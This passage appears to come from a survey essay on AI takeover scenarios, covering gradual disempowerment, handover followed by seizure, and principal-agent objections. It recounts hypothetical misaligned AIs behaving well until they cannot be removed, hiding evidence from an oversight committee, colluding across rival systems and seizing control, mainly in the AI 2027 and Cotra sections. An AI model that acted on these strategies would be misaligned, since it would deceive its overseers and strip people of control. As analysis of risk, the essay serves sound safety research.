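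The passage contains no measurements, and it treats matters of degree as if they had a definite end. Companies have lost many skills to machines and later paid to regain them. The best evidence for the pressure may be the advice in the rest of the paper. Hendrycks and his colleagues describe the danger vividly, yet they still tell states that AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into military command are increasingly essential. They list keeping meaningful human control over AI-assisted command among the "wicked" problems, which have no final solution and need constant attention. If people this worried recommend going ahead, less worried generals will presumably go ahead too.

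Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a similar argument about the person nominally in charge. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, starts with pressures people already feel. Students use AI for their assignments because other students do. Programmers and artists use it because competitors who use it will undercut their rates. He accepts that these people are delegating under pressure and have not lost control.

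Aguirre then imagines a chief executive whose competitors have AI aides that help them make better decisions faster, or a commander facing an enemy with AI-assisted command. Either would need a similar system, which would work at many times human speed. They might see it achieve what they wanted but hardly understand how. Besides taking orders, it would advise them on what to do, and the advice would be good "over and over again". He asks when their role will have shrunk to clicking "yes, go ahead".

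Elsewhere in the essay he argues that this isn't ordinary advice, because a person can't properly judge the reasons of a far more capable adviser, or tell whether it could have made an equally compelling case for the opposite course. A minister could try setting several AI advisers against each other, as ministers can with human advisers, but might be unable to judge the argument that followed.

Aguirre adds that fear of AI could lead people to give AI more control. If dangerous systems were loose on the internet, people might want well-behaved ones to contain them, and those would need enormous authority to do the job.

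The last part of his argument is weaker. He compares a person in command of a superintelligent system to a fern in command of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required everyone to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not control anything. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. In his summary, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has ways of varying. But people rarely need to control everything about a system. A passenger can choose where a taxi goes without knowing anything about its engine, as long as the driver is willing to go there. The fern fails partly because it can't state a goal, which people can do, so a great deal depends on whether the AI is misaligned.

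Aguirre also says that the AI systems in charge could "no more be turned off than oil companies, social media, the internet, or capitalism". But governments made oil companies take the lead out of petrol without shutting them down. People may still be able to regulate a system that they can't abolish. His own proposals rely on this, since he wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI while they still can.

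### Getting what can be measured

The third trading firm could protect itself because its losses were easy to measure. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what happens when important things are hard to measure. In its first part, AI systems do roughly what people train them to do, and humans still lose control of civilisation. In its second part, AI systems seek influence for themselves.

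Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error is a powerful way to achieve any goal with quick, measurable results. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly test whether the help has succeeded. Machine learning is largely automated trial and error, so it makes people much better at the first kind of task but helps less with the second.

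At present, human reasoning makes up some of the difference. A police chief might lower reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it, but officers, journalists and victims would notice and object. Christiano expects this correction to weaken as AI gets better at meeting measured targets. Law enforcement would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding its failures. Companies would profit at first by serving customers and later by manipulating them. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers persuaded them that their money was having the effects they wanted.

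People would notice some of this and try to fix it, but they would have to tell AI systems what counted as fixed, and that would again be something measurable. Many people would also be getting richer for a long time, and Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Human institutions have always gamed their targets in this way, and they have survived because people eventually change the targets. Christiano's forecast holds only if AI gets better at meeting bad targets faster than it helps people choose good ones. He gives a reason to expect this, but AI can also help journalists and auditors find out what a police force is hiding.

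### When institutions no longer need people

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues as further grounding for Christiano's picture of humanity "going out with a whimper". Kulveit and colleagues share Christiano's worry that AI will pursue a system's existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, but their main argument is different and begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do now.

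Governments and economies stay responsive to people partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. A less obvious reason is that they have always needed people to do the work and the thinking. A factory owner has to pay workers enough to live on, and a government can't collect taxes or fight a war if too many of its people refuse to cooperate. This protection arose without anyone designing it, because there was no other way to get things done, and it would weaken if AI provided one.

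Companies would replace workers, and then managers, with AI because it was cheaper and better. Wages are most people's main income, so people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. People's share of total spending could shrink even while they were getting richer. Suppose households spend $100 a year and AI-run companies spend $100 on supplies from one another. Household spending then doubles to $200, while the companies' spending grows to $19,800. The households can buy twice as much, but they have gone from half of all demand to 1 per cent of it. Land, electricity and investment will mostly go to meeting the other 99 per cent. If the companies bid up the price of land and electricity far enough, people could become poor in absolute terms too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this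 route in a flowchart, from the widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford what they need to survive.

A serious objection to the economic part of the argument is that people own the companies. If AI does all the work, its earnings go to human shareholders, who can spend them as they like. This suggests that the first result would be a small group of very powerful owners and a large number of people with no income. That would be terrible for most people, but in Bales's terms it would not disenfranchise humanity, since some humans would still be shaping civilisation. For everyone to be disempowered, the owners would have to lose control too. They might leave their decisions to AI because other owners did, which is the pressure that Hendrycks and Aguirre describe, or a state that no longer answered to people might stop protecting the owners' property.

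Culture here covers beliefs, customs, stories and political ideas. Until now, ideas could spread only through human minds. People have adopted ideas that ruined them, but an idea that destroys everyone who believes it stops spreading. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas, and might in time make up a large part of the audience. An idea could then spread because it did well among machines or exploited some human weakness, even if it didn't make people better off.

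Culture is the hardest of the three cases to assess. Wages and votes can be counted, but complaints about culture are hard to judge because every generation makes them, and some of the changes that earlier generations hated now look like progress. A person who deplored AI-made films in 2040 might be noticing a real loss of human influence, or might just dislike new things because they are older.

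The argument about the state is the most persuasive. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this gives citizens some power even where they have no vote. Troops can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can obstruct orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, and AI systems did the policing and ran the offices, a government might be very efficient but could ignore its citizens with few consequences for itself. Elections could still take place, but the winners would have less reason to care about voters between elections, and the work of government might be too complex for them to direct.

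Oil-rich countries provide a rough comparison. Their governments can live on oil revenue and tax the population little, which many political scientists think makes them less accountable. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Pensioners are another encouraging case. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. A group can evidently keep explicit control even when nobody needs its labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials run the system that pays them. No known state has had almost its whole population in the pensioners' position.

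### How losses spread, and who might resist

Kulveit and his colleagues don't think any one of these losses alone would be enough for people to lose control. If people lost their wages but kept their government, they could tax AI companies and share out the money. The danger comes from the links between the three systems. Economic power influences politics and what people believe, and changes in belief alter how people vote and spend.

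The grid company shows how this could work even if no AI wants power. Its AI does exactly what the board asks, which is to earn as much as possible. Data centres pay more for electricity than households do, so in a shortage the AI cuts off households first. The households complain to the regulator. The regulator's staff can't follow the grid's operations without AI analysis, which correctly shows that giving priority to households would reduce growth and tax revenue. Data-centre companies fund an AI-written campaign about why growth matters. The campaign persuades many voters, who have found AI advice reliable for years. The rules still let the company cut off households first, and the data-centre companies have more money the next year.

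If the voters instead won, and the government promised everyone an income from taxes on AI, they would make up for the economic loss by relying more on the state. This would serve them well as long as the state continued to answer to them, but if it stopped, they would lose their income as well as their influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that stories like this one leave out half of how societies behave. He says that Kulveit and his colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people who are losing their jobs and influence would be expected to organise, protest and vote for someone who promised to stop it. How people interpret AI also matters, separately from what it does. If enough customers believe that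 a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take over could provoke a social upheaval well before any AI is able to take over. Jedlička borrows a comparison from a history of military technology: an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

This is a fair criticism, and it applies at least as strongly to MIRI's prediction that humans will hand over the keys "willingly and enthusiastically". But it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself expects AI's future to branch or change direction abruptly, and some of the branches could be worse. Strikes and boycotts also work only because companies need workers and customers. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, that need will shrink, so people would have the most power to resist at the start, when the harm was small and the benefits of AI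 were most obvious.

### Whether an AI has to want power

MIRI's essay and the gradual disempowerment thesis both describe a world in which people have given AI systems a great deal of control. In MIRI's essay, the threat is an AI that develops robust goals incompatible with human survival and uses the position it has been given to pursue them. If every AI in the economy were trustworthy, handing over control would not pose this threat. The essay sets aside how an AI would acquire such goals, so Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking apply to it in full.

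The scenario Kulveit and his colleagues describe doesn't require any AI to have goals of its own. Each system could do exactly what its owner wanted, and people could still end up with no say, because the owners were competing with each other and their institutions no longer needed anyone else. Aligning individual systems better would therefore not be enough to prevent this outcome. Hendrycks's "erosion of control" is a similar scenario, since his description doesn't mention misaligned AI. Aguirre expects people to give away some control and AI systems to take some.

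The two versions would also unfold differently. MIRI's ends with an AI that keeps control against people's will, which is a takeover in the ordinary sense. In the other, people may lose control without anyone taking it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and without a single defining event. People would have nobody to negotiate with and no obvious time to raise the alarm.

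Two objections to the conflict argument apply differently here. The objection that AI systems might not act together doesn't weaken Kulveit's argument, which requires no coordination between them and is stronger if their owners are rivals. The objection that an AI dependent on human workers would have to take some account of them still has force, because people keep their leverage until machines can do nearly all of the work, including the physical work. If Lee is right that robots will take decades to replace people, electricians and nurses could still go on strike long after AI had taken over office work. If Cotra is right, they may keep that leverage for about ten years.

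## The view that handover comes first and seizure later

Some writers expect a handover followed by a conflict. In their view, people willingly give AI systems power because the systems are useful and rivals are doing the same. Some of the systems are misaligned and later refuse to give the power back, or use it against the people who gave it to them. By then the AIs control most of what would decide the conflict.

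This view requires less ability from an AI than Yudkowsky's does. But the AI must want power, which Kulveit's argument doesn't require, and it must keep people from acting on any suspicion that it does until they can no longer stop it.

### Good behaviour while people are in charge

The second part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* gives an early version of this view. Machine learning searches through a vast number of possible policies and keeps the ones that score well in training. Christiano worries that some of these will score well because they seek influence, and pleasing their developers is a good way to get it. Testing for good behaviour wouldn't remove them, since they would pass the tests for the same reason. They would be helpful for as long as this brought them more responsibility.

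Christiano expected the trouble to start in a crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail and disrupt others, and society might by then depend too heavily on automation to recover from many failures at once. An influence-seeking system would then have little reason to keep behaving well. The systems wouldn't need a shared plan, because each would be responding to the same opportunity.

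Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) works out the idea for one way of building AI. In its scenario, a company trains a single neural network on many kinds of hard tasks, such as developing software and writing novels, and rewards it when people rate its work highly. The company is racing its competitors and takes only the obvious safety precautions. The network learns a great deal about people, including what its raters like to see. Training favours whatever answers get the best ratings, and sometimes those are flattering rather than honest.

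While the developers can inspect and retrain the model, behaving well is its best policy almost regardless of what it wants. This changes once the company puts many copies to work on research. The copies work faster than people can and in ways people can't follow, and together they could seize the computers that record their ratings. A model that had behaved well to get high ratings could now get them more securely by taking control. If the developers had punished early signs of this, they might have trained the model to wait for a better opportunity.

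If Cotra is right, a record of good behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI will behave once it can't be removed. The grid company might trust its AI after ten faultless years, but the board could have removed it at any point in that time. An honest AI would have produced the same record, so the record doesn't support Cotra's fear either. Her conclusion depends on which motives training tends to create, and she draws it only for developers who do little more than reward work that looks good.

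### The "Race" ending of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this view in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that runs through 2027. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits in October 2027 into a "Race" ending and a "Slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the Race ending first because it seemed the most plausible.

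People delegate AI research first. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its models to help build the next. Its executives approve this because they want to stay ahead of their American rivals and of DeepCent, a Chinese company. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, which intensifies the race. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. Agent-3, OpenBrain's model at the time, also starts advising on how to divide up resources and deal with the government. People are sceptical at first, but Agent-3 builds a good record on short-term decisions.

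Its successor, Agent-4, arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. It also has Agent-4 protect the company's network, because Agent-4 is a superb hacker and the company fears Chinese spies. But Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. As a result, it wants to keep succeeding and growing, and treats the company's other rules as annoying constraints. It doesn't try to escape, because if it keeps looking loyal, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

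The safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't solve the problem.

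In November Agent-4 produces Agent-5. The committee gives the new model more autonomy over power plants, data centres, commercial products, lobbying and military research, because it promises a decisive victory over China. China's leader, frightened by evidence that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees. By December cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours a day.

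Next, in 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. The generals dislike taking humans out of the loop but do it anyway. Both countries also set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people move there for the high salaries and build factories to Agent-5's instructions. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

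In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race by replacing both countries' AIs with a single successor, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. But the AIs designed it, and it serves them instead. In 2030 it gets permission to expand into areas where people live. A few months later it kills nearly everyone, most of them within hours.

Somebody with the authority to refuse approves almost every step before that attack, usually because a rival is close behind.

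### When people could last have stopped it

In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 might already be able to launch a coup, but people could still probably switch it off, so it prefers to wait. Kokotajlo has since put the critical moment earlier. *Types of Handoff to AIs* dates the trust handoff to around September 2027, when the AIs are still obeying people's orders, and calls that handoff the "point of no return".

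The September date is hard to reconcile with the other ending, in which the committee votes to slow down in October and OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. Stopping was therefore still possible after September. But from that month, people's safety depended on their acting on ambiguous evidence against the system that guarded their own network. By December they would also have had to give up an adviser they liked and relied on.

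One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested another kind of handoff, which they called "epistemic". A president might make every decision personally but base them all on briefings written by Agent-4. The Oversight Committee is in much the same position by November. It can still refuse any request, but Agent-5 makes sure that evidence that would alarm it never appears.

The AI Futures Project expects most leaders of real AI programmes to hand off trust too early, putting AIs in a position to take over while the risks still outweigh the benefits. It also expects them to hand off decisions too late, keeping a human approving decisions long after that human mostly gets in the way. The group thinks this could lead to an awkward period in which AIs run their own data centres and improve themselves, yet problems they could solve go unsolved because people won't let them act. It isn't confident about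 this.

Leaders could easily make these two mistakes, because it is much easier to see who makes a decision than who could get away with disobeying it. A president knows whether he signs the orders, and voters will ask him about it. To find out whether the AI could ignore those orders, he would have to rely on experts who may be relying on the AI.

Leaders might also hand off trust knowingly. Kokotajlo's post gives the example of an arms race that is about to become a world war, where putting AIs in charge looks like the best remaining option. Two governments that can't trust each other's promises might want AIs to enforce a treaty. One reader went further and thought handing off trust could well be right despite a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. The committee reasons in roughly this way in October.

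### The "Slowdown" ending

In the other ending, public pressure and the committee's own fears lead it to vote 6–4 to slow down, so only two members' votes separate the two endings. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies have been using to communicate, which forces them to message each other in English that people and weaker models can read. The company also brings in several dozen outside experts. When researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work, the copies contradict each other. OpenBrain then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and it goes back to older models.

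OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. It is also less useful, speeding up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent, then regains it partly because the President effectively shuts down the AI projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

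People in this ending delegate almost as much. By the summer of 2028 a superintelligent model, Safer-4, is advising the American government and directing the construction of factories and robots, some of them for war. Its developers can't properly check it, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. People survive because Safer-4 really is aligned, which its developers achieved by looking for misalignment while they could still find it. AI 2027 says that even this takes an optimistic view of the technical problem.

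They also say they don't recommend the Slowdown ending. In July 2026 they published their own plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

### More like a coup than a war

People planning a coup often already work in the bases and ministries that an enemy army would have to capture. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups are mainly contests of coordination. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters who make their success look inevitable, for instance by seizing the radio station, can win with few troops. In Spain in 1981, armed officers took the parliament hostage.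 The king appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed within a day.

The comparison helps explain how AIs could win without being overwhelmingly stronger than humanity. They would already be inside important institutions, and copies of a single model might predict each other's actions more easily than human officers can. The Spanish coup failed because enough of the army stayed loyal, a protection that a country would have lost if its army consisted of AI systems.

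*AI 2027* makes this point about human plotters. Once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human military, power depends on who controls them, regardless of what human soldiers are willing to fight for. An executive who had secretly made the AIs loyal to himself could use them to take over. Some precautions work against both misaligned AIs and human plotters. In the Slowdown ending, methods that detect misaligned thoughts can also detect hidden loyalties. The committee also lets every member read the records of everyone's conversations with the AIs, so nobody can plot with one in private.

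The AIs could also use drones, laboratories and factories that people had built for other reasons, so they would not need exotic weapons. The hardest part of such a takeover would probably be automating the economy so thoroughly that it no longer needed people, and people would be glad to help with that. People might also depend on the AIs to tell them what was happening. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Its makers first had to get into the plant's systems, whereas an AI that ran a country's monitoring equipment would already have access.

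A sceptic could reply that people should keep weapons and dangerous laboratories under direct human control and let AIs do everything else. This sensible rule would block most versions of the story. It would be hardest to keep in the armed forces. In *AI 2027*, each side drops it for fear that the other already has.

### How the forecasts have moved

When the story appeared in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for such powerful AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could outdo the best human programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI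 for their work.

The change in November 2026 was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of this by November.

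Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer usually think the main obstacle comes after that, for instance in collecting data about other kinds of work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

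The new forecast supports the early part of *AI 2027*, in which a company hands its research over to AI. It has little bearing on whether a committee would vote to keep a suspect model, or whether generals would give it weapons. Faster progress could even make a conflict without a prior handover more likely, because governments and companies would have less time to delegate anything. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as expecting that AIs produced by this kind of acceleration will be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". In *AI 2027*, however, the first decisive handover happens inside one company within a few months, so it could still occur if progress were very fast.

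### Whether the AIs could stay hidden and act together

Agent-4 hides its aims rather badly, which weakens the objection that the scenario depends on misaligned AIs concealing their aims from September 2027 until 2030. The safety team becomes suspicious within weeks, a national newspaper reports the concerns, and the committee hears the case against Agent-4. It stays in use because the evidence isn't conclusive and stopping would be expensive. This is easier to believe than perfect secrecy, since people often keep using a profitable product while experts argue about whether it is dangerous.

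Agent-5 needs to be much better at hiding, but AI 2027 doesn't assume that it can talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for November 2027, when the committee wants to hear that all is well, but less so for the following two years, when a whole country would have to stay content while robots took over its economy.

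AI 2027 makes a more important concession about how the AIs think. In the story, Agent-3 and its successors reason in a form that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic".

The AIs must also act together. This is plausible for copies of one model that share a memory, although the Slowdown ending shows how much they depend on being able to communicate. It is a bigger assumption for Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. In the Slowdown ending, by contrast, Safer-4 strongly suspects that the Chinese system is faking its loyalty, and American diplomats warn China, but Chinese leaders think the warning is a trick. So rival AIs could expose each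 other, but people may have good reasons to distrust the accuser. A warning from a second American company might have been more convincing, but *AI 2027* assumes that no such company is near the front. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, drops that assumption. Christiano's version needs less cooperation, because his systems only have to fail at the same time.

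### What a scenario can show

A story with this much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it had ten essential steps, and each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten happening would be about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Readers can easily miss this because the details also make the story more vivid.

The authors admit that they have set themselves an impossible task, which they compare to predicting how a third world war would go. They consider the story much better grounded through 2026 than after it, and think that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they describe. Kokotajlo wrote a surprisingly accurate scenario in 2021, but *Introducing AI 2027* says they have no illusion that they will be as lucky again. They defend the detail by saying that it forced them to face questions they could have skipped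 in an abstract argument, and they planned to give prizes for the best rival scenarios.

They could add that the general view doesn't depend on this path. If there are many ways for people to hand power to misaligned AIs, the total risk could be well above 11 per cent even if each way is unlikely. But one story doesn't show how many other ways there are or how likely they would be. *AI 2027* is a good answer to somebody who can't imagine why sensible people would let this happen, but it is much weaker evidence that they would. The tabletop exercises provide some evidence, though the players weren't risking their careers or countries.

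## The view that delegating control is not takeover

Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists expect most delegation to AI to work like delegation to human managers, which leaves owners in control. A landlord who has never met her tenants, for example, still collects the rent and can sack the letting agent. If this view is right, people who fear a handover are confusing doing the work with holding the power. Some writers also think that people could one day be right to give up control completely. The two claims are independent, so someone could believe both that owners will keep control of their AI systems and that the world would be better run if they didn't.

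### Who gets the income

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) disputes the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He accepts that people will stop earning wages once AI can do all the work. But he argues that by default a small fraction of people will still own the capital, and that AI could invest the income for them.

Davidson also considers what would happen if AIs earned money. Because anyone could make more copies of them, competition might push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

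This casts doubt on the earlier example in which AI-run companies spent $19,800 a year on supplies from one another while households spent $200. If human shareholders collect the profits, the companies buy chips and electricity only because this eventually pays for something the shareholders want. The companies' 99 per cent share of spending then doesn't measure anybody's loss of influence. One reader replied that AI systems could make investment hard to distinguish from their own consumption. An AI that ran a factory might keep ordering better chips for itself and record them as a cost of production, and a tax on AI wages would not apply to those purchases. Davidson thought this was a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AIs wanted.

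Kulveit replied that owning something only helps if a state enforces the owner's rights, and that taxing AI also requires a state, so people would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why their dependence would increase, since property already depends completely on the state. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. This is a good answer, because wages, unlike dividends, protect people from a government that fails or turns on them.

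The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, however good the advice they got. Another reader replied that such rules would hold back AIs at least as much as people. Davidson thought the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest, at the expense of AIs and other humans. He thinks AI could easily leave most people with very little power, but he doubts it would leave everyone with very little.

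### Whether the people at the top would stay there

Davidson expects a fairly small number of people to control the leading governments and AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, these people can have truthful, superintelligent assistants that would warn them if they were about to lose everything. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which can often sustain cooperation because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation. Davidson therefore can't see how presidents and chief executives would compete so viciously that they all lost control. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

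The figure comes from notes he calls very rough, and it depends on what counts as solving alignment. Kulveit uses "aligned" to mean roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks people could still lose control gradually even if every AI met this standard. Davidson thinks such AIs would make the danger much smaller.

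Kulveit's main reply is that someone can hold office without holding power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say over the taxes and could spend the money, but today he has almost no say. Kulveit expects AIs in institutions to similarly serve the institution, whoever is nominally in charge. If the American government's AIs were loyal to the state as a whole, officials might end up rubber-stamping what the AIs did. If they were loyal to the president personally, the country would be moving towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

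Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave up the rest of their power more peacefully, after seeing what happened to kings who resisted. On this reading, the comparison points to a conflict over AI more than to a gradual loss of control that nobody notices. It still supports Kulveit's narrower point that an office can last for centuries after losing its powers.

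One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a better answer to the argument about truthful advisers, because it doesn't require anyone to be deceived. A ruler might knowingly accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain. If enough people took such deals, others would have to follow, since they would need power in the short term to have any in the long term. Davidson replied that a ruler whose AI represented his interests wouldn't need to make this trade. That seems right if the AI is both perfectly loyal and as competitive as any other. But the co-author expects the safest AIs to perform noticeably worse, which would tempt rulers to use less safe ones even though developers knew how to build safe ones.

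Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson says people with money will decide which films, ideas and companions succeed. He expects those who let AI exploit them to do visibly badly, and others to copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit objects that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He says people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power influence what Elon Musk thinks through anonymous accounts. Davidson answers that humans will own the AIs that produce culture. This is somewhat reassuring, but humans already own websites full of clickbait.

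Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People come to accept AIs pursuing their own aims some of the time, and prefer AIs that don't tell them what they are losing. Governments can't agree to stop, because each would need to inspect the others' AIs, and none will admit an inspector that it hasn't inspected first. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that keep, for their own purposes, more than 99 per cent of the value they create. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. But the scenario requires AIs that are misaligned yet don't seek power, and he doubts this would last. Millions of AI researchers would have years to fix the problem, and people would see it developing.

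### Whether a smarter agent is a worse one

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Economists call someone who pays for help a principal and the helper an agent. The agent usually knows things that the principal doesn't, and can use this to get paid more than the job requires. The extra pay is called an *agency rent*. The principal may also get less of what they want because they can't see what the agent is doing. Hanson calls this *agency failure*.

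Hanson thinks these losses probably grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose a steward produces $100 for an estate and takes or wastes $10, leaving the owner with $90. A steward ten times as productive would produce $1,000 and take or waste $100, leaving $900. The owner would be worse off with the better steward only if that steward took or wasted more than $910 of the $1,000. Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency to suggest that losses grow that fast as agents become smarter. Economists typically model agents as reasoning perfectly, and usually still find only modest losses.

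He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers.

Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the crown. Louis XIV inherited the French throne at four. Cardinal Mazarin governed for most of the next eighteen years and became one of the richest men in France, but Louis then ruled in his own right for more than half a century. Two hand-picked examples can't show how often advisers betray children, but they illustrate two different dangers, that an adviser will take the throne and that he will enrich himself while governing. Mazarin's fortune was an agency rent, which economists' models are designed to measure. The models are much less useful for predicting a coup, because they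 usually assume that somebody else, such as a court, will enforce the contract. A child king with brilliant advisers is fairly safe if other people command the army.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that the economists' findings don't transfer easily to AI. They argued that agency rents are too narrow a measure of what could go wrong, that the models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals, and that the results are brittle.

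Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, such as when they hide information from principals and from each other, are hard to replace, or can easily coordinate. Writers who fear a handover expect advanced AI to meet most of these conditions. They can therefore accept that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent worse and still expect trouble from an AI that nobody can check or replace. Hanson grants that AIs that earned income could save it and eventually control most capital, though he says this isn't the danger Christiano described.

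Researchers worried about AI agents have since taken up the same economics. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies it and the law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks online with little human involvement. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers call scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. If so, economics may help people design better checks on AI, even if it can't rule out a disaster.

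### Employees who could take the company

Onni, the commenter who compared Kokotajlo's trust handoff to employment, pointed out that boards and shareholders spend little time overseeing most companies. Society gives workers strong incentives not to destroy or seize those companies, so Onni didn't think "a handover of trust" described employment well. Onni suggested asking instead how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether power lies with one AI or many competing ones.

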